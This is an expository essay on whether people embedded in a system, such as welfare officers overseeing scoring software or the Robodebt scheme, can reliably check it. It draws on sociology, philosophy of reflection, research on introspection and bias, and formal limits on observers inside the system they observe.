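# Whether human reflection can be a stable check on the systems people belong to

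## What it means for a person to check a system from inside

Many systems depend on the people inside them to notice when something has gone wrong. A nurse reports a fault in the hospital's dosing software, an accountant queries her own firm's books, and a clerk approves or rejects what a computer proposes. Governments rely heavily on such checks when they automate public services. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Maxim Dedyaev, 2026) cites a 2022 survey by Ben Green of forty-one policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms.

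Checking an organisation from inside is difficult because the organisation has usually trained the people who watch it. It also pays them and supplies most of what they know about it. Philosophers, sociologists and, more recently, computer scientists have asked whether someone in that position can be detached enough to check it reliably, or whether the check needs something besides the person.

### A benefits officer at her desk

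In an invented case, a benefits officer works for a public agency that pays housing support. For each claim, a scoring program produces a number and a recommendation to pay or refuse, and the officer must approve or reject it. Formally, the decision is hers. But the agency trained her on past cases that its managers picked. It sets her a target of forty files a day. Everything on her screen comes from the agency's databases, and she seldom meets a claimant. When she rejects a recommendation, she has to write down why, and her supervisor sees a monthly count of rejections. Nobody in the office means any harm, and most of the recommendations are right.

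Caseworkers who decide welfare claims in one Dutch city come close to checking a system from inside. They use Avola, a program that applies the written eligibility rules rather than a statistical score, but they have the final say, according to the city's public register of algorithms. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) asked people from several organisations to map the arrangement. A legal adviser from a civil society group suggested that caseworkers might be short of time, and that they might have to justify any departure from Avola's recommendation in writing to quality assurance staff. The register could not show either of these pressures. The suggestion was conjecture, since none of the study's eight participants was a caseworker, but the adviser was right to look at the conditions under which the person with the final say exercises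 it.

The officer, her supervisor, the target, the database and the program form a socio-technical system, in which people, rules and machines work together so closely that none can be understood alone. The idea comes from research in British coal mines. In *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, Eric Trist (1981) recalls that in 1949 researchers from the Tavistock Institute in London were puzzled that mechanisation was not raising output as it should. They came across a seam in South Yorkshire where small groups of miners swapped roles and shifts and largely supervised themselves. Absenteeism there was low and productivity was high. Elsewhere in the same pit, where mechanisation had gone together with one-man-one-task jobs and coercive supervision, the industry's usual troubles persisted. Trist concluded that it was a mistake to study the people and the equipment separately. The same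 is true in the benefits office, where an officer who has an hour per file is a different safeguard from one who has ten minutes, even if both use the same software.

The officer is also an embedded agent, meaning an agent that is part of the world it observes and acts on, smaller than that world and made of the same parts. The term comes from the theory of artificial agents, and *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains it with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his mind and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. She cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it, because she is smaller than it is and would have to model her own choices too. The officer is in Emmy's position, though official descriptions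 of human oversight tend to put her in Alexei's, outside the system. Her past approvals may be in the data that engineers use to adjust the program, and her rejection count affects how her supervisor treats the next officer.

To be more than a relay, the officer would have to reflect, which means stepping back from her own beliefs, aims or role and asking whether they are justified. In *Making our Way through the World*, the sociologist Margaret Archer uses a somewhat wider notion, reflexivity, which is people's regular use of their ability "to consider themselves in relation to their (social) contexts and vice versa". Archer grants that the concept has no sharp boundary. Someone assembling a flat-pack wardrobe who wonders what comes next and looks at the leaflet is reflexive only in a weak sense, since the answer is in the leaflet. The same is true of an officer who wonders what the manual's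 rule is for a score of 62, but she is reflecting if she wonders whether a score of that kind ought to decide a family's rent.

### Detecting, judging and taking effect

A check on a system must be able to detect that the system is going wrong, judge it by a standard the system does not dictate, and change or stop it. Reflection happens in a person's head, so someone can reflect a great deal without changing or stopping anything.

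Suppose the program recommends refusing a claim because the database still lists wages from a job the claimant has lost. To detect the fault, the officer has to notice that the record is out of date. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of searching and judging for oneself, makes this harder. She then has to judge whether the refusal is wrong. If the agency's manual gives the database priority, the refusal is correct under the agency's own rules, and she can call it wrong only by appealing to some other standard. The statute that created the benefit is enough, provided the agency's managers cannot rewrite it to suit themselves. Finally, her rejection of the recommendation has to stand, and if out-of-date records affect thousands of files, her warning has to reach someone who is able and willing to repair the database.

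Because a failure at any step lets the fault through, the chances multiply. The following figures are an illustration, not measurements. Let each number be the chance that a step succeeds, given that the steps before it did:

- at 0.9 each, 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so the officer stops about 73% of faults;
- at 0.6 each, 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, so she stops about 22%.

An officer who is fairly good at everything still misses more than a quarter of faults. If better training raises detection from 0.6 to 0.9 but leaves the other abilities unchanged, the total rises only to about 32%. An average can also hide which kinds of faults get through. An officer who stops 73% of faults may be catching every typing error while missing every flaw in the scoring rule. Real agencies often could not supply these numbers. In the Dutch city, de Troya and colleagues found that the official impact assessment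 of Avola gave no error metrics and described errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached to it".

The last factor can also be close to zero while the others are high. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government ran a programme to recover welfare overpayments that became known as Robodebt. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how officials took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26 to get a fortnightly average, and compared that average with what the person had reported each fortnight. If the average was higher, the person had to disprove the difference or face a demand for repayment. Suppose someone earned $26,000 in six months of work and then spent six months on benefits. They would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, even when they had truthfully reported no income.

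Staff saw this, and *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Anna Macdonald, 2023) collects their warnings, which a public inquiry later documented. In November 2014, before the programme began, a policy official objected that averaging did not comply with the legislation. In early 2016 a compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, wrote to her supervisor and an internal help desk that "we are being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists". A year later the head of her department assured staff that it had not changed how it assessed income. The Canberra Times reported that Taylor wrote back to warn the head that she was being misled. The programme continued for more than two years after that letter.

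Taylor detected the fault and judged it by a standard her department had not given her, but she had no effect on the scheme. We cannot tell from her case how often frontline staff notice such faults, since an inquiry hears from those who spoke up and has no count of those who saw nothing or kept quiet. Still, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) evidently thought that what staff noticed did not reliably lead to change. It recommended "genuine and receptive consultation" with frontline staff on new programmes, and processes for managers to review and respond to their feedback.

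*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives a definition closely related to this three-part one, in which a person overseeing an AI system is effective if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access (roughly, being in a position to know what matters), self-control and fitting intentions. Epistemic access corresponds to detecting and causal power to taking effect, but the definitions differ on the part in between. Fitting intentions are those that suit the person's role "or some other relevant standard", and for an insider it matters a great deal which of these applies. An officer who sincerely wants to do her job as the agency defines it has intentions that fit her role, but if the agency has defined the job badly, she will conscientiously approve bad refusals.

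### When a check is stable

A check can work well in its first month and be useless three years later. A check is stable if it can still detect, judge and take effect as the system grows, changes and resists.

Growth is the most obvious threat to this kind of check. If the agency takes over a neighbouring district and raises the target from forty files a day to a hundred and twenty, an officer who works seven and a half hours a day still has the right to say no, but her time per file falls from about eleven minutes to less than four.

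Change can also take the decision away from the officer. Dedyaev, drawing on older studies of public administration, points out that a frontline official can soften a rule in an individual case, but once the rule is written into software, someone has to redesign the software to soften it. The officer may still notice problems and judge them well, but the choice that mattered now belongs to a designer she has never met. Dedyaev also thinks ordinary political pressure tends to move welfare systems from helping claimants towards policing them, because money saved and violations found are easier to count within a budget year than harm prevented. Reversing the change takes a court, a legislature or a scandal. Michigan switched on MiDAS, a program for detecting unemployment fraud, by a single administrative decision. It falsely accused tens of thousands of people, and the reversal took nine years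 and a $20 million settlement. Dedyaev examines six American cases, which is too few to show how common this pattern is. One of them is a counterexample, in which the operators of a homelessness prevention system in Los Angeles County deliberately put the burden of its errors on the state.

People in a system can push back against someone who checks it. A supervisor asks why one officer's rejection count is so high, or a manager sends the awkward files to someone more obliging. Some people go further. In 2017 Australia's Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government, looked into Robodebt, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that a senior official intentionally misled that investigation. The Ombudsman concluded in April 2017 that the programme complied with the law. The department, which had paused the programme in January, started it again and stopped only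 after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging did not comply. Unlike Taylor, the Ombudsman was outside the department, but that did not help much while the department controlled the documents.

### Can an insider see it, judge it, change it?

People who argue about inside criticism often confuse three questions: whether an insider can see the whole system, judge it fairly, or change it. Inside criticism can be worthwhile even if nobody sees everything from within, and the fact that people criticise their institutions doesn't show that the criticism works. A junior officer who understands very little of her agency can still stop a wrongful refusal. Its chief executive might understand nearly all of it but measure its success only by the budget.

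Emmy argues that insiders cannot fully see a system because a part cannot contain a full and accurate model of the whole that includes it. Logicians and computer scientists have formalized this limit for certain kinds of observer. The case for the insider is that correcting a fault rarely requires a model of the whole. Taylor could see from one set of payslips that averaging could produce a debt that didn't exist, without having a model of the Australian state.

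Whether the officer can judge fairly is harder to settle. She learned what a normal claim looks like, and what counts as generous or strict, from cases the agency chose. If its past practice was harsh, harshness will look ordinary to her, and careful thought that starts from the same examples may well lead her to the same standard. But agencies seldom teach only their past practice. Hers also taught her the statute and told her to treat claimants fairly, so she can judge its practice against both. She also knows which boxes staff tick without reading, which an outside inspector may not.

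Taylor's letters are the obvious evidence for pessimism about whether people can change a system from inside, but the Yorkshire miners are evidence that they can. With their union's support, the miners themselves proposed how to staff the new seam, and by Trist's account they recovered a way of working that mechanisation had destroyed. But their area manager had devised the technical side of the scheme and wanted it to succeed, and Trist championed such experiments as well as writing their history.

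All three questions involve the dispute between structure and agency, one of the oldest in sociology. Structure means the lasting arrangements that shape and limit people's choices, such as class, law, organisation and custom. Agency is people's capacity to act on their own account. Émile Durkheim and Karl Marx explained social life mostly through structure, while others start from individuals and treat institutions as the sum of what individuals do. Many later theorists, including Anthony Giddens and Pierre Bourdieu, tried to combine the two, but they disagreed about how far people can step back from the structures that shape them.

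Archer defends agency by attacking what she calls "social hydraulics", the habit of explaining conduct entirely by the forces acting on people. Logs float and stones sink automatically, but a person who can lift something can also decide not to. People in the same position do different things, and she thinks nobody can explain this without asking what they cared about and what they concluded when they thought it over. They can cooperate with a rule, adapt to it, resist it or subvert it. On this view the benefits officer is free to step back, and if she doesn't, that is partly her own doing. But Archer writes that people deliberate "always fallibly", and in *Fractured reflexives* (2014) she discusses people who cannot use reflection to form projects and monitor themselves and society.

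Defenders of structure can accept that the officer has an inner conversation and ask where she got its vocabulary. Bourdieu uses the term habitus for the dispositions people absorb from their position until its demands feel like common sense. An officer with a well-formed habitus has no doubts about the score to suppress, much as Alasdair MacIntyre's railway official never thinks to ask what his trains are carrying. If two officers at neighbouring desks act differently, their upbringings, earlier jobs and prospects of promotion may explain why, without assuming that either can stand back from the system.

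Public institutions tend to explain failures by both individual choice and workplace culture. After Robodebt, the Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024) found that twelve current and former officials had breached the code of conduct 97 times, which makes sense only if they could have acted otherwise. The report also attributes some of their actions and omissions to workplace cultures that "discouraged openness, curiosity, courage and collaboration".

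## Whether reflection corrects a person's own judgement

A benefits officer who reconsiders a refusal is making a common assumption, that a judgement deserves more trust once it has survived a second look. Philosophers since Descartes have mostly agreed. But some of them mean that reflection has authority, so that its verdicts settle what a person ought to do, and others mean that it tends to be accurate. These claims differ because a verdict can have authority over a person and still be wrong.

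### Why philosophers gave reflection authority

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) starts from desires, and Ted Sider defines its terms in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. A person's will is the desire that moves them to act, and someone who wants a particular desire to be their will has a second-order volition.

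Suppose two addicts both take a drug. One hates her craving and wants her desire to stay clean to win. The other also has conflicting desires but doesn't care which one wins, and Frankfurt calls this kind of addict a wanton. Both act on their strongest desire, but only the first has taken a side, so the craving defeats her when it wins. Frankfurt concludes that second-order volitions, which are wants about which desire will move us to act, are part of what makes someone a person, and that people have free will when the desire that moves them is the one they want to be moved by. An officer who wants to clear her files by lunch, and wishes this didn't affect how she reads them, has a milder form of the first addict's problem.

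Christine Korsgaard, in *The Sources of Normativity*, her Tanner Lectures of 1992, argues from attention rather than desire:

1. People can turn their attention to their own perceptions and desires, which she thinks other animals cannot do.
2. Once someone has an impulse in view, she has some distance from it. It no longer simply moves her, and she has to ask whether it gives her a reason to believe or act.
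3. While she reflects, she cannot go forward without a reason, and the mere strength of the impulse doesn't supply one.
4. To call something a reason is therefore to say that it has survived this scrutiny. Korsgaard's phrase is "reflective success".
5. Scrutiny needs a principle. Nobody can simply impose one on her, because she could question that too, so she has to adopt one as her own.
6. Which principle she adopts depends on her practical identity, "a description under which you value yourself", such as being a parent, a believer or a psychiatrist.

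Obligations come from what such an identity forbids. A psychiatrist who betrayed a patient's confidence, for example, would lose part of what she values in herself. Korsgaard knows that people often fail to do what they have concluded they should. Following Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop and philosopher, she says that reflection has authority over us but not irresistible power. She also denies that introspection gives certain knowledge of one's own mind. Experiments showing that people misread themselves therefore don't refute her, but they matter to anyone who wants to use the reflective agent she describes as a safeguard.

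### What checks the reflecting self?

Korsgaard raises the main difficulty herself, using an imagined case. A lawyer's rich client has died and left his money to medical research. The lawyer then finds a later, valid will among his papers that leaves everything to a worthless nephew. She could suppress it. She would disapprove of herself for doing so, but she has read David Hume and believes that people disapprove of injustice because unjust acts usually do harm. Suppressing this will would stay secret and do good, so she decides that her disapproval is poorly grounded and sets it aside. But she has no reason to stop there, because she can also ask whether her inclination to do what is useful gives her a reason to act.

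Most people would say the lawyer was right before she started reflecting. Each step in her reasoning looks like the correction of a prejudice, but together the steps lead her to defraud an heir.

Frankfurt's account has the same gap, since a desire about desires is still a desire and a person can ask whether she wants to have it. He later answered that the series of higher-order desires ends when a person identifies wholeheartedly with some of her desires. Scanlon reads this as a shift of interest from moral appraisal to "an ideal of psychic health". A person can end an inner conflict by becoming wholehearted without having settled it well. For example, an officer who wholeheartedly believes that most claimants are cheats has no inner conflict that would prompt the officer to question that belief.

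Korsgaard ends the series with a more demanding claim. She argues that people must value humanity itself, because whatever particular identities they have, they need some identity because they are reflective human beings. That would rule out the officer's contempt for claimants. Critics doubt that she can stop there, because if nothing counts as a reason until someone endorses it, the value of being human needs endorsing too.

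Hilary Kornblith turned this regress into a general objection in *On Reflection* (2012). If first-order beliefs need checking because they may be false, the beliefs people form while checking may also be false. People check a belief with the same memory and prejudices that they had when they formed it. In a later book, *Second Thoughts and the Epistemological Enterprise*, he mocks the idea of "second-order magic". But he calls reflection "a mixed bag" and accepts that it sometimes helps.

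Kornblith judges a way of thinking by whether it reliably leads to the truth, and he uses psychology to argue that reflection often doesn't. Ambardekar (2024), in *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection*, finds two arguments in this critique. In the first, Kornblith assumes that people can check a belief only if they know why they hold it, and argues that they are bad at knowing this. In the second, he argues that reflection seldom improves beliefs, because people remember the evidence that suits them and look for flaws in the rest.

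### How well people can explain their own choices

The classic evidence on whether people know their own reasons comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In one study, 52 passers-by in a shop looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when the interviewers suggested it.

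In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name things such as a detergent. The word pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. Although the students remembered nearly all the pairs, they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it.

Nisbett and Wilson think that people explaining their own reactions guess at a plausible cause, as an outsider would. Their best evidence is a study in which 152 students read an upsetting scene from a John Updike novel, some without a passage describing a baby's dirty crib. Leaving the passage out made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene. Yet 86% of those who had read the passage said it had made the scene more moving, and those who hadn't read it predicted much the same, so reading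 it gave students no better idea of its influence.

Nisbett and Wilson point out several of the studies' weaknesses. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. The shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking study misunderstand what introspection is supposed to be about. The studies show that people often can't report their reasons accurately, even moments later, but not that they never can.

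In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographed faces and asked which was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but in three of the fifteen trials used a card trick to hand over the rejected one. People noticed at once in only 13% of the swaps, and in about a quarter even on a count that included later suspicions. In the other trials with a swap, they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes praising features that only the face they had rejected had. The researchers call this "choice blindness".

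Which stranger's face a person prefers matters little, so Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg tested moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). They had 160 people rate statements on a questionnaire, then secretly reversed two of the statements. When asked to discuss their answers, 69% of the participants accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and many defended it. They may still have had good reasons for their original answers. But if a person can argue fluently for the opposite of what she said a few minutes ago, her fluency isn't a reliable sign that she has found her real reasons.

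### Seeing bias in everyone else

If the officer can't see what influenced her, she might at least accept that she may be biased. Pronin, Lin and Ross, in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), found that people more readily accept this about others than about themselves. They gave 24 Stanford students descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for success and blaming failure on circumstances. On a nine-point scale, the students rated the average American's susceptibility at 6.75 and their own at 5.31. The gap was smaller among another 30 students, who compared themselves with classmates. At San Francisco's airport, 76 travellers also thought themselves less biased than other travellers.

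Another 91 students rated themselves on traits such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than the average Stanford student. They then read that most people overrate themselves in this way. Only 19 of the 79 accepted that they would score lower on an objective measure. Some of the other 60 may have been right, but it is unlikely that all of them were. People can, in a sense, reflect on a judgement and still fail to correct it.

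The original samples were small, but Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021) repeated the main studies with 969 people in Hong Kong and the United States, and the result held up (*Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*). In their largest sample, people rated others at 6.48 and themselves at 4.69, and only 109 of 621 admitted overrating themselves.

The cause of the gap is less certain. Pronin (2007) suggests that people look inward for signs of bias, find none because bias mostly works unconsciously, and conclude that they are unbiased. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, found the gap again in two experiments with 1,057 people but suspect that the questionnaires contribute to it. These tell participants that people in general show a bias, then ask how much the average person shows it. Participants may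 rate the average person as biased simply because they were told so, and they were told nothing about themselves in particular.

That explanation fits another of Pronin's experiments less well, because people in it judged a particular partner whose answers they could see alongside their own. Pairs of strangers took a bogus test of social intelligence, and the experimenter randomly gave one of them a high score and the other a low one. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the person with the high score thought the test more valid. People in those 15 pairs thought their partner's score had swayed the partner (4.30 on a seven-point scale) more than their own had swayed them (3.57). The difference is modest and the group was small. When the question referred to a "self-protective" tendency, the difference was smaller (4.07 against 3.67) and not statistically significant.

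Intelligence doesn't reduce the bias blind spot, people's tendency to think they are less biased than others. West, Meserve and Stanovich, in *Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot* (2012), found that if anything abler people had a larger blind spot. They also write that most biases are weaker in abler people, as a LessWrong post, *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, points out in correcting the magazine's claim that the study showed clever people to be more biased. So abler people might be right to rate themselves as less biased. Mandel and colleagues tested this and also found a weak link between ability and the blind spot (a correlation of 0.20), and on three of six tasks abler people did show less bias. But people who claimed to be less prone to a particular bias than others mostly weren't. West and colleagues also found that people without a blind spot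 were no better at avoiding the biases, which suggests that modesty is not much of a safeguard either.

### Procedures that do help

People can correct bias in their own judgement when given a specific check to carry out, but just telling them to be fair seems to achieve little. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave students with strong views on the death penalty two studies of whether it deters murder, one favouring each side. Students told to be as objective and unbiased as possible still found the study that supported their view more convincing and became more sure of that view, as people normally do. Others were told to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had pointed in the other direction, and this largely removed the bias.

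Training can also help. In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Carey Morewedge and colleagues found that a single session with a computer game that gave players feedback on their own errors reduced several biases by about a third immediately. At least two months later, the biases were still about a quarter lower than before the training. An instructional video had smaller immediate effects.

The instruction that worked in the death penalty experiment directs people's attention to the evidence, while "be unbiased" directs it to themselves. Ambardekar uses a similar distinction against Kornblith. A detective believes the butler is the murderer but no longer knows why he thinks so. He goes back through his evidence and realises that the butler's employer planted some of it. He has corrected his mistake without finding out why he made it. So people can check a belief without knowing their own reasons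 for it, and the experiments on introspection do not count against this kind of reflection.

They don't show that it happens often, and Ambardekar doesn't claim that they do. Ambardekar grants for the sake of argument that people thinking alone seldom change their minds for the better, and bases the defence of reflection on what happens when other people disagree with them.

### Rebuilding the boat at sea

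Otto Neurath, a philosopher in the Vienna Circle of the 1920s and 1930s, compared people revising their knowledge to sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea and can never put it in dry dock. They can replace any plank as long as they stand on others. This is a good answer to the regress, because a person can check a belief against other beliefs that she isn't doubting at the moment, and she can examine those later. She doesn't need a higher faculty that is beyond doubt. If the officer suspects that the database is wrong about a claimant's wages, she can look at his payslips, and if the payslips seem odd she can ring the employer.

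The same holds for values. Korsgaard recalls an objection to Francis Hutcheson, an eighteenth-century philosopher who thought people judge right and wrong by a moral sense. His opponent said that our approval of a moral sense that favours kindness is trivial if it comes from that same sense. A moral sense that favoured malice could presumably approve of itself too. Hutcheson replied that people can't ask whether something is good without taking some point of view, but they have more than one. They can judge their moral sense by whether it benefits others, or by whether it serves their own interests.

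The harder case is one in which the fault lies in the faculty that does the inspecting. Ambardekar describes another detective, who suspects the butler because he hates people of the butler's race. Asked whether he has good reasons, he looks at the circumstantial evidence and finds it sufficient. Going back through the file won't help him as it helped his colleague, because the prejudice affects how strong each piece of evidence looks. (Löb's theorem sets a related limit on what formal systems can prove about their own reliability.)

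Whether a person can correct a bias depends on how much of his thinking it affects. If an investigator's racial hatred distorts how he weighs testimony but not how he counts, he can count how many of his cases collapsed in court and compare the suspects' races. A person can also work around a bias without detecting it in himself. Ambardekar cites an experiment in which employers in Boston and Chicago received invented résumés, and those with white-sounding names drew 50% more calls for interview. An employer who covers the names before reading résumés only has to believe that he might be prejudiced, and he is more likely to learn that from the experiment than from introspection.

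But the detective might explain his collapsed cases by saying that the courts are soft on people of that race. Then the belief he could have used to correct his bias is biased in the same way, and more thinking will probably make him surer. Someone who has been drinking and wonders whether she is fit to drive has a milder form of this problem. The number of empty glasses, or what she decided before her first drink, would be a better guide than how clear-headed she feels.

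The officer can't always tell which of these situations she is in, because reflection may end the same way in all of them. Korsgaard describes that ending with the exclamations "Good!" and "Right!", which mean that the work of reflection is done. This satisfaction is evidence of a right judgement only to the extent that it follows right judgements more often than wrong ones.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 of the officer's first 100 judgements are right. She thinks them all over and ends up satisfied with 95% of the right ones and 85% of the wrong ones, which makes 76 right and 17 wrong. The judgements she is satisfied with are right about 82% of the time (76 in 93), hardly better than the original 80%. She caught three mistakes but also came to doubt four correct decisions. If she instead compared every file with the payslips, and ended up satisfied with the same 76 right judgements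 but only 8 wrong ones, the figure would rise to about 90% (76 in 84), though she might feel just as satisfied after only thinking them over.

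## What an observer inside a system cannot know

Even if the officer remembered every file, knew her own reasons and weighed the evidence without any of the biases that psychologists have measured, she would still be part of the agency she was checking. That alone would limit what she could know. Physicists, logicians and computer scientists have proved several such limits for idealised observers, which could be people, instruments or computers. Because the proofs are exact, we can also work out which kinds of knowledge they don't rule out.

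### Two bits of memory in a three-bit world

A bit is anything with two possible states, 0 and 1. Imagine a world that consists of three bits, A, B and C, where A and B are an observer's memory. The world has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible states, but the memory has only 2 × 2 = 4. If A is 0 and B is 1, the world could be in state 010 or 011. The observer can't tell which, because its memory is the same in both.

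The observer can still find out about C by copying it into A. Afterwards A and C match, so a memory of 01 means the world is in state 010. The observer then knows the exact state of its world, but only if it can assume the copying worked. If the copying failed, the world might be in state 011 and the memory would look the same. Copying also erases whatever A held before.

### Breuer's theorem

In *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (1995), Thomas Breuer proved that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The theorem holds in both classical and quantum physics, whether the system develops deterministically or partly by chance.

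The physicist S. N. Mayburov restates the theorem in *Quantum Information and Wave Function Collapse* (2008), and for classical systems the reasoning is short:

1. The observer is part of the whole system, so the state of the whole fixes the state of the observer. Mayburov calls the observer's share the restricted state.
2. Whatever the observer knows at a given moment has to be stored in its own state. If two states of the whole have the same restricted state, the observer holds the same record in both and can't tell them apart.
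3. At least one such pair exists. The observer has fewer degrees of freedom than the whole, meaning fewer quantities that can vary independently, so something outside it can change while it stays exactly as it was.

An observer inside a system has to infer the state of the whole from its own state. *Information Constraints in Quantum Measurements and State Collapse* (2010) describes this step as an inference map and notes that it can be ambiguous, because several states of the whole can fit one state of the observer. Gathering more evidence over time doesn't remove the ambiguity, because the observer has to store the earlier evidence in its current memory. If an officer in an agency hires an assistant, the two of them know more than she did alone, but they are still smaller than the agency that contains them.

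The word "all" matters in the theorem. The observer in the three-bit world did learn the exact state of its world, because it had already excluded half of the eight states by trusting the copy. *The View from Within* (Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves, 2026) studies how much an observer can learn with such background knowledge. Its observers live in a simple classical world of particles with positions and momenta. An observer learns about an object by interacting with it, which leaves a trace in the observer's physical state. To read the trace, the observer has to know how the interaction worked and what states its measuring equipment could have started in.

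In this model, even an observer with complete access to its own state often cannot escape the limits. If it has only partial information about how its equipment started out, it can learn at most half of the object's variables, much as in Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, although nothing in the model is quantum. A limit also remains for measurements that must give the same result when repeated. Observers in the model face tighter limits when they predict an object's future than when they work out its past. Unlike Breuer's theorem, these results depend on the laws of one artificial world, but they count against the hope that perfect introspection would be enough.

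Aerts (2018) argues in *Undecidable classical properties of observers* that perfect introspection is impossible. Even if an observer never makes a mistake about some yes-or-no fact about itself, Aerts shows that it can't also observe perfectly that it never makes this mistake. The proof resembles the liar paradox. If the observer correctly reported "I am not observing this perfectly", it would be observing it perfectly, and the report would be false. Aerts accepts that real observers can be right with high probability about many things. Someone else can also confirm that an observer is reliable, but that person faces the same question about their own reliability.

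*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) derives a similar limit without relying on a paradox. It starts from the fact that any system that models itself must leave out detail. The system therefore gives the same description to two physical states that differ only in the missing detail, however intelligent it becomes.

### Questions a device must get wrong

David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute studies which questions an observer can be guaranteed to answer correctly. In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), he points out that observing, predicting, remembering and controlling have a common structure. In each case, someone prepares a question and later gets a yes-or-no answer.

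Let U be the set of all possible histories of the universe, each covering the whole of time. Wolpert defines an inference device as two functions of the history u:

- the setup function X(u), which is how the device is prepared in that history, including the question it is considering;
- the conclusion function Y(u), which is its answer, 1 for yes and −1 for no. Each answer occurs in at least one history.

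Let Γ(u) be what the device is supposed to find out, such as the weather at noon. The device "weakly infers" Γ if, for every possible value γ, some setup guarantees a correct answer to the question "Is Γ equal to γ?". Formally, for every γ there is an x such that, in every history u with X(u) = x, Y(u) = 1 if Γ(u) = γ and Y(u) = −1 if not.

Wolpert's smallest example has three histories. With weather in place of his bare numbers, it looks like this:

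| History | Setup | Answer | Sky at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | yes | cloudy |
| b | 2 | no | cloudy |
| c | 1 | no | clear |

Setup 1 gives the right answer to "Will it be cloudy?" in both histories where it occurs. Setup 2 occurs only in history b, where the device can only answer "no" to "Will it be clear?", and "no" is right. The device therefore infers the weather under Wolpert's definition, which counts even answers that are right by accident. This makes his negative results stronger, because a device that fails this lenient test would also fail a stricter one.

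Proposition 1 is that for every device there is something it cannot infer. To prove it, let Γ be the device's own conclusion, Y. To infer Γ, the device would need a setup that guarantees a correct answer to the question "Is your answer no?". If 1 means yes and −1 means no, the correct answer is always −Y(u), the opposite of the device's answer. The device would therefore have to make Y(u) equal to −Y(u), which is impossible because Y(u) is either 1 or −1.

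The question can be about the rest of the world, not only about the device being asked. Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and the position of every object, and could therefore calculate the whole future. Wolpert puts Laplace in that role. The states of the universe in which Laplace is thinking "yes" at eleven o'clock will turn into a particular set of states by noon. Laplace is asked beforehand whether the universe will be outside that set at noon. Either answer will be wrong, because the universe will be inside the set if he concludes "yes" at eleven and outside it if he concludes "no".

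The result holds even in a finite universe without chaos or quantum effects, and even if Laplace has a machine more powerful than any possible computer. It also holds if he answers after the event, or if somebody has typed the future value into his computer. He still has to read the output and reach a conclusion, and the question is about that conclusion.

An observer might build a second intellect to infer what the first cannot, then a third, and appoint an overseer to assign each question to one of them. But the group as a whole gives one final answer, so it is itself an inference device and Proposition 1 applies to it. An agency that puts a quality team above its officers and an inspector above the quality team may correct many mistakes, but there will still be some final verdicts that it can't be guaranteed to get right.

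Such questions would seldom arise in a benefits office by chance, but someone could create one on purpose. Suppose the officer suspects bad files in one of two piles and has time to inspect only one. A manager reads her diary to see which pile she has chosen and moves the bad files to the other. However clever she is, she will pick the wrong pile as long as the manager can see her choice first. If she tossed a coin just before inspecting, she would find the bad files half the time. Demski and Garrabrant describe the same remedy for rock-paper-scissors, where an opponent who is good at predicting people has no advantage over a player who chooses each move with a probability of one third.

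### Why Alice and Bob can't both be right

Proposition 1 allows someone else to infer what the officer can't, but Proposition 2 limits how far people can do this for each other. Wolpert shows that two devices cannot infer each other's conclusions if they are "distinguishable", which means that every setup of one is compatible with every setup of the other.

In his illustration, someone asks Bob, "Is Alice thinking yes?" and asks Alice, "Is Bob not thinking yes?" Bob is right if they give the same answer, and Alice is right if they give different answers. So exactly one of them is right in each of the four possible combinations of answers.

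The general proof follows the same lines. If Alice and Bob could each infer the other, Bob would have a setup that guarantees Y(Bob) = Y(Alice), and Alice would have one that guarantees Y(Alice) = −Y(Bob). Because they are distinguishable, both setups occur together in some history. In that history, Y(Bob) would equal −Y(Bob), which is impossible. If an office rota ensured that Alice and Bob never faced those two questions at the same time, they would not be distinguishable and the contradiction would not arise. Devices that are not distinguishable can sometimes infer each other.

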